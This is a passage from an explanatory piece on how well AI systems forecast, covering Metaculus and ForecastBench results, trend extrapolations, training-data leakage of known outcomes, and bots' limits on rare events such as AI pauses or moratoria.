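AI systems already forecast better than most people, and they are closing the gap with the best humans. A bot that Metaculus built on a Claude model came 33rd of 1,130 in the site's spring 2026 tournament, but it ranked in the lower half of the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. If the trends continue in a straight line, AI would match the best humans in November 2026 on ForecastBench and around June 2027 on Metaculus. Both dates are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the ForecastBench date runs from December 2025 to January 2028.

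Claims that AI has already overtaken superforecasters are mostly based on questions whose outcomes were known by the time the models were tested. The model must forecast as if the outcome were unknown, but the answer may be in its training data or appear in a search result. This would be a serious problem for tests about pauses, because the events of 2026 received so much coverage that it would be hard to keep information about the Fable order from influencing the forecasts of a model trained afterwards.

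There is little evidence on how well AI systems forecast restrictions on AI. Metaculus ran two versions of a question on whether Biden's revoked reporting rule would be in force at the end of 2025, and the forecast from the version that included bots was less accurate than the forecast from the version for people. This is only one question, and the bots of 2025 are already out of date.

The main advantage of AI forecasts for now may be their low cost. Alexander's forecast took five minutes and cost $8. For the price of one expert workshop, a researcher could ask an AI system hundreds of related questions, such as the chance of a licensing law by 2027, 2028 and 2030, with and without a cyberattack. Human forecasters have often contradicted themselves on such questions, and a researcher could at least check the system's answers for the same problem before trusting any of them.

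Bots still struggle to forecast rare events. In Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the winning bot makers stopped their systems from giving very high or very low probabilities, because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. This limit helped them win, but a bot that never goes below 3% gives the same forecast for a moratorium with a 3% chance as for one with a 0.1% chance.
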